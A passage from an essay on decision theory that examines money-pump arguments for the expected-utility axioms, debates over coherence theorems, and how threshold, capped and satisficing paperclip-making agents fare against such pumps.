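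Arntzenius and colleagues also argue that each choice in a ruinous sequence can be rational, and that the agent merely cannot control what it will do later. But this excuse would work equally well for an agent that violates finite Independence. It depends on the claim that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents cannot bind themselves to a plan. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that this claim has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory and should be rejected.

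Their objection is more convincing against endless series of offers. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* examines one of their cases, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. She can eat any finite number safely, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave Eden. Each slice seems worth eating whatever she does about the others, so she eats them all. Because the whole apple has limited value, a ceiling on her utility doesn't protect her, so the case is poor evidence against unbounded utility.

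Gustafsson thinks foresight prevents exploitation in these cases. He imagines a trader who keeps offering an agent more money. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has, but if it never stops, it must give everything back and pay a little extra. An agent that expected to accept every later offer would foresee that accepting the first would lead to a loss, and would refuse it. So rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer. Wherever it stops, it could have gained more by stopping later, but Gustafsson thinks an agent shows irrationality only if it pays for something it could have kept for free. This defence doesn't help Lin, who pays to prevent the stranger's visit because she looks ahead.

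### What a ceiling costs

Even Russell and Isaacs have doubts about ruling out unbounded utility. They quote McGee's complaint that bounding utility would oblige a person to give up a thousand years of happiness, starting at some sufficiently distant date, for a Snickers bar today. They also discuss a man named Methuselah who would trade a guaranteed dollar for any nonzero chance of extending his life, provided the extension is long enough. His preferences seem reasonable to them but require unbounded utility. They conclude that it is reasonable to be suspicious of the countable principles.

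*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that the difficulty also arises in gambles with just two outcomes. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then to exchange that for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred years. Each exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living at all, although the prize is 10^50,000 years.

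Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. They call it timid if it sometimes permits refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. If a theory isn't timid, a series of exchanges like the devil's can make the probability of winning as low as one likes, with every exchange an improvement. Transitivity then makes the last ticket better than the first, so the theory is reckless. A theory that is neither timid nor reckless must therefore reject Transitivity.

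A theory that ranks gambles by expected value is timid exactly when value has an upper bound, and reckless otherwise. Suppose an agent's utility from x clips is x/(x + 9), so that 8,991 clips for certain have a utility of 0.999. A 99.9% chance of any larger number has an expected utility below 0.999, because no outcome reaches 1. The agent therefore refuses a 0.1% risk of getting nothing, even for a trillion times as many clips. An agent whose utility equals the number of clips accepts that risk, but it also gives up the 8,991 clips for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough number.

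A designer may want a machine that makes paperclips to refuse these bets, but refusing them is harder to accept when the outcomes are lives saved or years of suffering. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a lower limit on value, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

They also point out that, for a timid theory, the best action can depend on remote events that the agent can't influence. Suppose the agent with utility x/(x + 9) counts every clip in the universe, and can add either 8,991 clips for certain or ten million with a probability of 99.9%. It takes the certain 8,991 if no other clips exist, but takes the gamble if another planet already has a million clips. A designer can remove this dependence by having the utility function count only the clips the agent makes.

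## How money-pump arguments work and what they assume

The tickets that trap Lin have infinitely many possible prizes, but a money pump against an agent with cyclic preferences needs only three ordinary options and a slightly worse version of one of them. Gustafsson requires that the agent know every offer in advance, because losing to someone who knows more than you doesn't show that you are irrational. The simplest pump fails under this requirement.

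### Foresight against the dean

The academic prefers the full professorship to the associate post, the associate post to the assistant post, and the assistant post to the full professorship. Suppose the dean again offers him the assistant post, then the associate post and finally the full professorship, but charges $20 only for the last swap. If he treats each offer as if it were the only one, he still accepts all three.

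An academic who knows the schedule can use backward induction. He works out what he would do at the last decision, then uses that to work out what he would do at the one before it. At the last offer, he would pay $20 to swap the associate post for the full professorship. Accepting the middle offer would therefore leave him with the full professorship minus $20. He prefers the assistant post to that, so he would refuse the middle offer. The opening offer therefore amounts to swapping the full professorship for the assistant post, which he accepts. He ends up with a contract he prefers to his original one, and the dean earns nothing.

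### The Upfront Money Pump

In Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, the dean can get his money by asking for it at the start. The academic holds the full professorship throughout, and accepting any offer ends the series of offers.

| Decision | Offer | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay $20 and keep the full professorship | The dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | Swap it for the associate post | The dean makes offer 3 |
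| 3 | Swap it for the assistant post | He keeps the full professorship for free |

At decision 3, he would accept, because he prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. At decision 2, refusing would therefore leave him with the assistant post, so he would take the associate post instead. At decision 1, refusing would therefore leave him with the associate post. He prefers the full professorship minus $20 to the associate post, so he pays, although he could have kept the same contract for free by refusing three times.

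Paying is sensible for someone who knows how he would act later. The academic can't count on himself to refuse three times, because he knows he would want to accept the later offers. Gustafsson accepts that paying is sensible and blames the academic's preferences instead.

The order of the offers also makes the argument more secure, because it avoids the assumption, normally made in backward induction, that an agent would choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. One older pump, in which the exploiter repeats offers that the agent refuses, needs this assumption, so an agent that expected one irrational choice to lead to others could rationally refuse to take part in it.

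The Upfront Money Pump rests on a weaker assumption. Gustafsson assumes only that the academic stays rational, and trusts himself to stay rational, as long as he has made no irrational choice. If he could reach decision 3 without an irrational choice, he would accept offer 3, so refusing offer 2 would have been irrational, which is a contradiction. If he could reach decision 2 without an irrational choice, he would accept the associate post there, so he should have paid the $20 at decision 1, which is another contradiction. Refusing to pay is therefore irrational.

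The loss can be large. If the academic's preferences stay the same when the dean adds a little money to every contract, the dean can add more rounds, with higher fees, before these three. Gustafsson describes a version in which the victim pays over $1,000,000.

### What the argument takes for granted

Besides backward induction, the argument relies on several assumptions:

- What an agent should choose depends only on what it can still reach, and not on options it has already given up.
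- If an agent prefers one option to another, it still prefers that option after a small enough souring.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If some preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

The assumption about souring prevents an agent from escaping the pump by refusing to give anything up. The souring needn't involve money, but it has to take away something the agent wants, and such a thing may be hard to find if the agent already has enough of everything. Some goods also come only in whole units, and an agent may prefer one option to another by less than the value of one unit. Gustafsson suggests replacing the certain loss with a small chance of it. The exploiter then profits only some of the time, but still risks nothing.

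The academic might object that the same contract with a different history is a different outcome, as it is for utility functions over whole histories. He could then rank the full professorship minus $20 lower when he could have had the professorship for free, and so refuse to pay.

Gustafsson limits this move by counting two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He applies this rule to someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. This person may think staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. Gustafsson allows the person to care about cowardice, so staying at home counts as two different outcomes and the preferences are no longer cyclic. He doesn't allow the person to care about which alternative they turned down,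 apart from what it shows about their courage.

This goes well beyond the four axioms. It may be a reasonable view of human rationality, but whether a machine has preferences about how it got its paperclips depends on how it was built, and having them isn't a mistake that training would have to correct.

The academic could also try what Gustafsson calls self-regulation, which means avoiding any choice that might lead, through later permissible choices, to a result he wouldn't have picked if offered all the options at once. He wouldn't have picked the full professorship minus $20, so he would refuse the dean's first offer. Gustafsson replies that, by the proof above, that refusal is still irrational. He also describes a pump that self-regulation can't stop, which we can adapt to the academic's case.

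This time the academic holds a raffle ticket that gives him a one-third chance of winning each of the three contracts. The dean offers to leave him alone if he pays $20. If he refuses, the dean will hold the draw and then offer him, for $40, the contract he prefers to the one he has won. If his preferences are strong enough, he will pay the $40 whatever he wins. Refusing leaves him with the same chances of each contract and $40 less, so he pays the $20. Self-regulation doesn't help because both of his initial choices lead to a result he would not have picked.

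### When an agent cannot rank its options

The designs of the five paperclip agents don't make their preferences circular. Gaps in preferences are more relevant to limited goals, because an agent that accepts anything good enough may not rank the options it accepts. These gaps violate Completeness, and money pumps against agents that have them are harder to build.

Thornley's example of a Fabergé egg and a wedding album shows how the simplest money pump works. The agent starts with the egg and prefers it to the egg minus a dollar, but can't rank the album against either. A trader offers to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. The agent's preferences allow both trades, and if it makes both, it loses a dollar. But they also allow it to keep the album after the first trade, in which case the trader has only swapped the album for the egg and may have lost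 money.

Gustafsson argues that the agent should keep the egg. If it makes both trades, its mistake can't be trading the album for the egg minus a dollar, because by then the egg is gone and the agent doesn't prefer the album. So the mistake is giving up the egg. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does afterwards, so giving up the egg is a mistake even if the agent would then keep the album.

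An agent that takes this advice can be exploited in another way. In Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, the agent holds the egg and, as before, accepting any offer ends the series.

| Decision | Offer | What a cautious agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the egg and pay $1 | Accept |
| 2 | Keep the egg and pay $2 | Either |
| 3 | Swap the egg for the album | Accept |
| 4 | Swap the egg for the album and pay $1 | Either |

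At decision 4, the agent can't rank the egg against the album minus $1, so it might choose either. If it refuses offer 3, it could end up with the album minus $1, and it couldn't get anything it prefers to the album. A cautious agent would therefore accept the album at offer 3. At decision 2, the agent can't rank the egg minus $2 against the album, so it might choose either. If it refuses offer 1, it could end up with the egg minus $2, and it couldn't get anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So it pays the dollar, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

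### Never choosing worse than it refused

In 2023, Thornley proposed that an agent can avoid this money pump by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Suppose such an agent swaps the egg for the album. It has turned down the egg, so it won't trade the album for the egg minus a dollar.

The policy also defeats the Precaution Money Pump. The agent won't take the album minus a dollar after refusing the album, or pay $2 after refusing to pay $1. If it refuses offer 1, it can therefore end up only with the egg or the album. It prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, and it doesn't rank the album below the egg minus a dollar, so it has no reason to pay.

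Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences. He assumes that the agent knows all the offers in advance, uses backward induction, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turns down A and must then choose between B and C. The policy could force it to act against a preference only if it preferred A to B, and so had to take C, but preferred B to C. By transitivity, it would also prefer A to C. But an agent with foresight wouldn't have turned down A for a choice between two worse options. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a similar, formal choice rule and proves that agents with gaps in their preferences can use it to avoid dominated plans.

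The policy can lead to bad outcomes for an agent without foresight. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a later post that discusses Thornley's argument, imagines someone who turns down a first suitor, finds every later one worse, and so rejects them all and grows old alone. The policy also requires the agent to remember what it has refused.

The policy conflicts with the assumption that a choice depends only on the options the agent still has. Gustafsson considers a similar rule, that an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He agrees that his argument for Completeness would fail if rationality required following this rule, but he doesn't think it does. Suppose the agent planned to keep the egg, but now has to choose between the egg and the album minus a dollar. It ruled out the album minus a dollar only because it could have had the album for free. It no longer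 can, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking the album minus a dollar now.

But Thornley doesn't need rationality to require the policy. He needs only that a capable agent might follow it, and Gustafsson's account also leaves the agent free to keep the egg. Gustafsson says his argument for caution applies even to an agent that is certain it would choose the album over the egg minus a dollar. This is hard to accept, because an agent that reliably follows Thornley's policy can swap the egg for the album and stop there, without giving up anything it preferred to the album.

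Gustafsson's arguments for Transitivity and Independence assume Completeness. His argument for Continuity, which he describes as almost a money pump, assumes the other three axioms. If agents can safely have gaps in their preferences, these arguments don't show that such agents must obey Transitivity, Independence, or Continuity.

### Sticking to a plan

Thornley's policy uses the past to settle choices that the agent's preferences leave open. Resolute choice goes further, because a resolute agent follows a plan it has adopted even when it would have chosen differently without the plan. In the Upfront Money Pump, the academic could resolve to refuse all three offers and keep his full professorship without paying. But at decision 3 he would have to turn down the assistant post, which he prefers to the full professorship.

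The academic could act against his preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference already takes account of everything the academic cares about. A defender could reply that following the plan leaves the academic better off than if he had never made it, because without it he would have paid the $20. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but that at decision 3 the alternative to carrying it out is the assistant post, which the academic prefers.

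Alternatively, the academic could change his preferences when he adopts the plan, so that he no longer wants the other posts. He would keep his $20, but Gustafsson thinks this concedes the argument, because if the academic has to give up his circular preferences to avoid a loss, there was something wrong with them.

The academic could also make himself unable to accept the later offers, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. Gustafsson replies that this would be an extra option at the start, which the original problem doesn't include. If we add it, we can also give it a cost so high that the academic would rather pay the dean. Gustafsson says the same about adding an option to change one's preferences.

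Or the academic could care about keeping to his plans, or about not being exploited, for its own sake. Gustafsson objects that once the free contract is no longer available, having missed it is a sunk cost, and that caring about sunk costs is irrational. He acknowledges that a purely formal decision theory wouldn't include this restriction.

These objections have less force when the question is how machines will behave. A programmer can write a system that chooses a plan at the start and then carries it out. Gustafsson may be right that this system faces a different decision problem from the academic's, but it still doesn't pay the dean. It can avoid that loss without changing its preferences, so it doesn't have to become an expected-utility maximiser.

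### Is there a theorem?

Thornley's larger claim was that writers on AI had been citing theorems that don't exist, since no theorem proves the first premise of the coherence argument. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms to utility functions, and neither involves dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but Thornley points out that the standard ones constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

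The closest candidate is the complete class theorem, which concerns policies for acting on observations. Roughly, it states that a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every possible circumstance a nonzero chance. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Yudkowsky replied that money pumps can justify both assumptions, Transitivity and Completeness. He defended Transitivity with the familiar pump against circular preferences. For Completeness, he argued that if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction helps the pump, and the agent won't object. He thought that adding the complete class theorem then gives at least one coherence theorem. Thornley answered that an agent following Thornley's proposed policy would object to some of those swaps.

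Thornley also answered that ruling out circles isn't enough to establish Transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but can't rank A against C, violates Transitivity without having a circle of strict preferences. A commenter suggested a pump in which a trader offers this agent a choice between A and C. If the agent takes C, the trader charges it a penny to move to B and another to move to A, leaving it with A minus two pennies. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would see where taking C leads and choose A at the start. He conceded that a different pump works if the agent is indifferent between A and C. A trader can pay it a dollar to move from A to C, then charge it a dollar to move to B and another to return to A.

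Another critic offered a small theorem about money pumps. Suppose that an agent has a price for moving between any two states of the world, and that no round trip has a positive total price. If the agent would pay to move from the first state to the second, and from the second to the third, then it would demand payment to return from the third to the first. The theorem is valid, but as the critic acknowledged, giving every move a price already assumes Completeness.

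Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock, which can't pursue a dominated strategy because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of something that powerfully steers the future, doesn't pursue a dominated strategy, and can't be viewed as a maximiser. Thornley replied that one can treat a rock as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent that prefers A to a worse version of A and can't rank B against either.

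Thornley is right about the logic, since the cited theorems assume Completeness. But his example doesn't show how such an agent would behave in a realistic task, which was Yudkowsky's challenge. One commenter thought that an agent with a single gap would hardly differ from a maximiser. Thornley agreed, but pointed out that an agent can have any number of gaps and may then behave very differently.

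*Let's look for coherence theorems* tries to state the missing theorem precisely. It considers games in which the player is uncertain about some hidden fact and may be unable to rank some outcomes. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the hidden fact is, and better in at least one case. The conjecture is that if a strategy doesn't maximise expected utility under any choice of probabilities and of utilities that fit the player's ranking, then some other strategy dominates it.

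A counterexample shows the conjecture is false in general. The hidden fact is a whole number. The player can refuse to play or choose a number by pressing a button that many times. The player loses by choosing the hidden number and wins by choosing any other. Winning is better than refusing, which is better than losing.

No strategy dominates refusing, because any number the player chooses might be the hidden one. But refusing doesn't maximise expected utility. Suppose winning is worth 1, refusing 0 and losing minus a million. The probabilities of infinitely many numbers add up to 1, so some numbers have a probability below one in a billion. Choosing one of them has a positive expected utility. The same reasoning works for any finite utilities, as long as winning is better than refusing.

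The counterexample needs games with no fixed limit on the number of turns. The post reports that the complete class theorem proves the conjecture for one-turn games. The post leaves open whether the conjecture holds for longer games with a fixed limit.

A commenter objected that avoiding dominated strategies is too weak a test, since it allows a player to turn down excellent odds just because a loss is possible. This is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but it also counts against the original argument, because an agent can be far more cautious than any expected-utility maximiser and still avoid dominated strategies.

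### A possible loss

Even a successful money pump shows only that an agent would lose something in some possible situation. Gustafsson considers that enough because he thinks an agent's rationality shouldn't depend on which offers it happens to get. He doesn't assume that such situations are likely or try to show that circular preferences tend to have bad effects.

A prediction about AI systems does depend on how likely they are to face situations in which an incoherent agent does worse. Grace, in setting out the coherence arguments, adds that these situations "may not arise". To run the Upfront Money Pump, the dean has to know how the academic ranks all three contracts, control the order of the offers, and convince the academic that refusing one will bring the next. If the dean gets the order wrong, he may give the academic a preferred contract for free, as he did in the simple version.

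## Accepting any gamble above an expected-value threshold

An agent that follows the threshold rule has no circular preferences and no gaps in its preferences, so money pumps that rely on either don't work on it. It can still violate Independence. To check whether it does, we need its ranking of all gambles, which we can get by treating its choices as its preferences. The agent then ranks gambles by min(E[U], t), where U is the quantity it cares about. It considers all gambles with an expected value of at least t equally good, and below t it prefers a higher expected value.

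Suppose U is the number of clips and the threshold t is nine. The agent is indifferent between nine clips, ten clips and a one-in-a-million chance of ten million clips, and it prefers any of these to eight clips.

This ranking satisfies Completeness and Transitivity because it compares real numbers. It also satisfies Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then Y must average less than nine. The agent therefore still prefers X to Y when X is mixed with a small enough chance of Z, and still prefers Y to Z when Z is mixed with a small enough chance of X.

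### Three versions of Independence

Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of Independence. Each relates the agent's preference between X and Y to its preference between two mixtures. The first mixture gives X with some probability and Z otherwise, and the second replaces X with Y.

| Version | Requirement | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | If the agent prefers X to Y, it does not prefer the mixture with Y to the mixture with X | obeys |
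| Strong | If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers the mixture with X to the mixture with Y | violates |
| Biconditional | X is at least as good as Y exactly when the mixture with X is at least as good as the mixture with Y | violates |

The strong version is one of the four axioms. The threshold agent violates it, as we saw, by preferring nine clips to eight but being indifferent once each is mixed with 1,000. An invented example shows that the agent also violates the biconditional version. It is indifferent between ten clips and nine. Mixing each half and half with eight clips gives expected values of 9 and 8.5. Only the mixture with ten meets the threshold, so the agent now prefers that mixture.

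However, the rule never reverses a preference. If the agent prefers X to Y, then X has the higher average. Mixing each with Z in the same proportion still gives the mixture containing X the higher average. Capping both averages at nine can make them equal, but it can't make the agent prefer the mixture containing Y.

Gustafsson notes that the weak version can't replace the strong one in the axioms for expected utility. For example, the threshold rule satisfies the weak version and the other three axioms but doesn't maximise the expected value of any utility function over outcomes.

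### A pump that needs a reversal

Gustafsson's basic money pump for Independence works only on agents that violate the weak version. He describes someone with Allais-like preferences, who prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million.

Suppose this person holds the one-in-three chance of $3 million, which comes in two stages. They first enter a draw with a two-in-three chance of winning, and if they win, they flip a coin for the $3 million. An exploiter offers to go away for a small fee. If the person refuses and wins the draw, the exploiter will offer them $1 million in place of the coin flip.

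The person knows they would accept the $1 million, so refusing to pay the fee amounts to taking a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They prefer the one-in-three chance of $3 million, even after paying a small fee, so they pay it. They could have kept their original gamble for free by refusing both offers.

The pump works because the person prefers $1 million to the coin flip, but prefers the mixture containing the coin flip to the mixture containing $1 million. An agent that follows the pure threshold rule never has such a pair of preferences, so this pump doesn't work on it.

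### The assumption a sated agent rejects

Gustafsson tries to defend the strong version by turning a tie into a reversal. Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between the mixture of A with C and the mixture of B with C. Gustafsson considers A⁻, a souring of A that the agent still prefers to B. He assumes that if A⁻ is worse than A, the mixture of A⁻ with C is also worse than the mixture of A with C. By Transitivity, the mixture of B with C is then better than the mixture of A⁻ with C, even though A⁻ is better than B. The basic pump applies to this reversal.

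Suppose A is nine clips, the soured version of A is eight, B is seven and C is twenty. The threshold agent prefers nine clips to eight and eight to seven. Fifty-fifty gambles between C and each of nine, eight and seven clips average 14.5, 14 and 13.5 clips respectively. The argument requires the agent to prefer the first gamble to the second, but all three pass the threshold, so the agent is indifferent and no preference reversal follows.

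Gustafsson calls the assumption the Strong Principle of Unidimensional Stochastic Dominance. He argues that even someone who dislikes risk should accept it, because the soured mixture is at least as likely to lead to a bad outcome. He also notes that the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends the common choices in Allais's example, accepts an even stronger principle. But the threshold agent rejects the principle because it has enough clips on average, not because of its attitude to risk. Here the principle is also a special case of the strong version of Independence, so it can't give the agent a separate reason to accept that version.

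The agent can still lose clips through its indifference. Suppose it has a half chance of nine clips and a half chance of twenty, and a stranger asks it to promise to hand over the nine if it draws them. The promise would leave it with a half chance of twenty and a half chance of nothing, which averages ten. This passes the threshold, so the agent may agree. If it does, half the time it will end up with nothing when it could have had nine.

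Making the promise is a dominated strategy, but the agent is equally free to refuse, so this isn't a forcing money pump. Making the promise also doesn't break Gustafsson's rule against paying for something one could keep for free, because that rule applies only if the agent prefers the option without the payment, and this agent is indifferent when it makes the promise. A designer may still not want an agent that gives away its clips so easily.

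For the biconditional version, Gustafsson also assumes that any souring of an option is worse than the original. This means that the agent always prefers more of whatever the souring takes away. The threshold agent rejects this assumption too, since losing one of ten clips makes no difference to it. But an agent can reject the assumption for clips only if it doesn't also care about something else that an exploiter could take.

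### How a tie-breaker creates a money pump

The threshold rule alone doesn't determine which of many acceptable gambles the agent will take, and some may use far more resources or cause far more disruption than others. A designer therefore has good reason to make the agent care about something besides the threshold. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) treats this freedom as an advantage of not maximising, because an agent can use it to choose safer actions. For example, the agent could prefer actions with few side effects, or actions close to those of a trusted default policy.

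Suppose the designer adds the tie-breaker "spend less money". The agent still compares gambles by min(E[U], 9), but when two tie, it prefers the one with lower expected spending.

In another invented example, the agent has a 50% chance of getting eight clips and a 50% chance of getting twenty. If it gets eight, a trader will offer to replace them with nine for $1. Before the draw, the agent can pay 10 cents to prevent this offer.

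| Plan | Expected clips | Capped at nine | Expected spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to block the offer | 14 | 9 | $0.10 |
| Don't pay, and buy if it draws eight | 14.5 | 9 | $0.50 |
| Don't pay, and don't buy | 14 | 9 | $0 |

If the agent draws eight clips, it will buy, because eight is below the threshold and it puts clips before money. It foresees this, so it doesn't expect to carry out the plan in the last row. The other two plans tie on clips, and blocking the offer is cheaper, so the agent pays 10 cents. Whatever it draws, it ends up with as many clips as if it had refused both offers, but 10 cents less.

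Gustafsson's argument works once the tie-breaker is added, because the agent then always cares about losing money. It prefers getting nine clips and losing a dollar to getting eight clips. But when each option is mixed with a chance of twenty clips, both mixtures pass the threshold, so the agent prefers the one with eight clips because it doesn't risk losing the dollar.

The agent can lose money even if it doesn't rank money strictly below clips. Suppose it subtracts 0.01 from the capped average for every dollar it expects to spend. After drawing eight clips, it will pay any price below $100 for the nine. Before the draw, it will pay up to half that price to block the offer, so it can lose almost $50.

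The tie-breaker does not have to involve money. An agent that tries to limit its side effects could cause a small disturbance now to stop itself from causing a larger one later, even though it could have avoided both.

### Paying not to know

Operations researchers encountered a similar problem in the 1970s. In chance-constrained programming, a planner minimises cost while keeping the probability of success above a threshold. This is also a threshold on an average, since the probability of success is the average of a quantity that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) gives an example in which information has negative value, and perfect information is worth even less than partial information.

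Suppose a shop must meet demand with at least 90% probability. Demand surges on one day in ten, and meeting a surge would require $50 of extra stock. Without a forecast, the shop can ignore the surges and still meet its target. With a perfect forecast, it knows when a surge is coming, and on those days it can meet the target only by spending the $50. The forecast therefore costs the shop an average of $5 a day, and the shop would pay not to receive it.

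In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, Nau uses a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information in this framework. Both the shop and the clip agent run into trouble because they apply the threshold again after learning something new.

### Applying the threshold once

One repair is to apply the threshold only at the start, to the whole plan. The clip agent would compare the three plans in the table, choose to refuse both offers, and stick to that choice. This defeats the pump, but if the agent draws eight clips, it has to turn down a trade it would accept if it applied the threshold again. The repair is therefore a form of resolute choice.

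Gustafsson discusses an argument by the philosopher Johanna Thoma that bears on this repair. Thoma argues that the pump for Independence relies on two standards of rationality, which conflict at the later offer. Under the first, an agent aims at each moment to get what it then prefers among the options still open. Under the second, its preferences among the plans open at the start set its aims. Gustafsson replies that an agent forced to violate one of these standards is irrational, and that the two never conflict for an expected-utility maximiser. This reply is convincing only if the agent has to meet both standards, and a designer could build an agent that follows only the second.

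Such an agent turns down nine clips because it might have drawn twenty, although it now knows that it didn't. Gustafsson would call the missed twenty irrelevant. He considers a possible counterexample from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. She prefers the toss to choosing a child herself, and she still wants to follow the result afterward, even though the other child could have won. Gustafsson answers that she values fairness, so a treat won in a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat she chose to give. This defense isn't available to the clip agent if it cares only about clips and money.

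Applying the threshold once also makes planning harder. Planners normally use backward induction, which relies on Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal when the agent reaches it. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, notes that this principle can fail for agents that don't maximise expected utility. He proposes methods in which the agent's successive selves cooperate, and reports that they prevent the agent from being money-pumped or paying to avoid information, and are practical to compute.

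Dima and colleagues' algorithm first works backwards to calculate the range of expected totals that the agent can achieve from each state. The agent then plans forwards from a starting target, setting itself a new one after each step so that the targets average out to the original.

For example, suppose that a coin flip determines how many clips an agent can make: between four and eight after tails, and between eight and sixteen after heads. Before the flip, it can achieve any average from six to twelve. If its target is an average of exactly nine, halfway along that range, it also aims for the halfway point after the flip, making six clips after tails or twelve after heads. An agent that instead reapplied the threshold of nine after the flip would make eight clips after tails, the most it could.

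If the agent's preferred action would miss the target, the algorithm randomizes between that action and one that misses in the other direction, so that the average meets the target. The user can also set targets for several quantities at once. In the pump, the user could ask for an average of at least nine clips and no spending, which the agent could achieve only by refusing both offers. Dima and colleagues prove that the method meets any achievable target if the agent knows the relevant probabilities, faces finitely many states and can never return to an earlier one.

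An agent told to achieve at least a certain average starts out as a satisficer. But its later targets can have upper limits below the most it could achieve, so it avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer does.

### What a plan-wide average permits

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, examine an example by Moshe Haviv in which a plan-wide limit can reduce earnings. A system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. It has a 50% chance of entering a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it can choose to earn $10 or $20 a step, and choosing $20 means spending 10% of its time in bad states.

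Taken alone, the $20 option is within the limit. But the limit applies to the average of that option and the region that the system might have entered, even though it is already clear that the system didn't enter it. That average is 15%, which is above the 12.5% limit, so the system must choose $10. Chong and colleagues show that this choice is still optimal if the limit is 5% instead of 12.5%, because the other region has used up the rest.

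A limit on an average can also be too permissive. In another example, a person wants to limit the expected share of time they spend broke to 30%. If their chance of winning the lottery is below one in eleven, the best plan is to squander the money if they win, because winning is too unlikely to change the average much. A machine could likewise meet a safety requirement of this kind while behaving very badly in rare situations.

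One response is to require the limit to hold in every case. This requirement rules out squandering the lottery money, but no plan satisfies it in Haviv's example, because the system can't avoid a 50% chance of spending 20% of its time in bad states. Chong and colleagues therefore propose limiting only what the agent's decisions can affect. In Haviv's example, the limit would apply separately to the $10 and $20 options, and the system could then choose the $20 option. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) reports another solution to Haviv's example, based on the risk that remains from each point onwards.

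### Moving the cap inside the utility

The other repair is to cap each outcome before averaging, so that the agent maximises E[min(U, 9)] and twenty clips in one case can't make up for a shortfall in another. In the tie-breaker pump, blocking the trader's offer then has an expected capped utility of 8.5, from a half chance of eight clips and a half chance of an outcome capped at nine. If the agent instead keeps its 10 cents and pays the dollar for nine clips when it draws eight, the expected capped utility is 9, so it does that. It would make the same choice before the draw as after it, so it has no reason to block the offer.

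The drawback is that the capped agent no longer accepts a gamble just because its average is high enough. The threshold agent accepts a half chance of eight clips and a half chance of twenty, while the capped agent tries to remove the expected shortfall of half a clip. Like any capped maximiser, it will stop before it is certain of reaching the cap only if its utility function also penalises further effort.

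## Taking the first acceptable option, or a random one

The last two of the five paperclip agents both test whether a plan is "good enough". One takes the first plan that passes, and the other picks at random among the plans that pass. If the test is a threshold on averages, both have the same trouble with gambles as the threshold rule. To set that aside, suppose every option yields a definite number of clips and nine or more is acceptable.

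Two different kinds of agent could follow either rule. An indifferent agent doesn't care whether it has nine clips or twenty, so it can break the tie by taking the first option or a random one. A settling agent prefers twenty clips to nine but still takes nine if that option comes first.

### Choosing from a list

Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, study agents that meet their options in some order. Their satisficer has a strict ranking of all the options. It takes the first one that is no worse than a threshold option, or the last one on the list if none qualifies.

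One of their consistency conditions is Partition Independence. If the agent splits a list in two, chooses from each part and then chooses between the two winners, it must end up with what it would have chosen from the whole list. Rubinstein and Salant prove that this is equivalent to requiring that deleting an option the agent didn't choose never changes its choice.

Choosing the first acceptable option meets both conditions. Suppose the list is 8, 12, 9, 20 and only 8 is unacceptable. The agent takes 12. If it splits the list in the middle, it takes 12 from the first half and 9 from the second, then chooses 12 over 9 because 12 comes first. Deleting any of the other numbers doesn't change its choice. But the agent fails a further condition, Order Invariance, because it takes 20 when the list is reversed.

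Rubinstein and Salant also prove that a rule satisfies Partition Independence exactly when it maximises some ranking that allows ties, and breaks each tie by always taking the first tied option or always taking the last. The satisficer's ranking has two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, so it is the ranking given by the step utility. If the agent instead took the best available option when none was acceptable, its ranking would be that of the capped utility, min(x, 9). So when no gambles are involved, an agent that takes the first acceptable option chooses exactly as a maximiser whose utility has a ceiling could.

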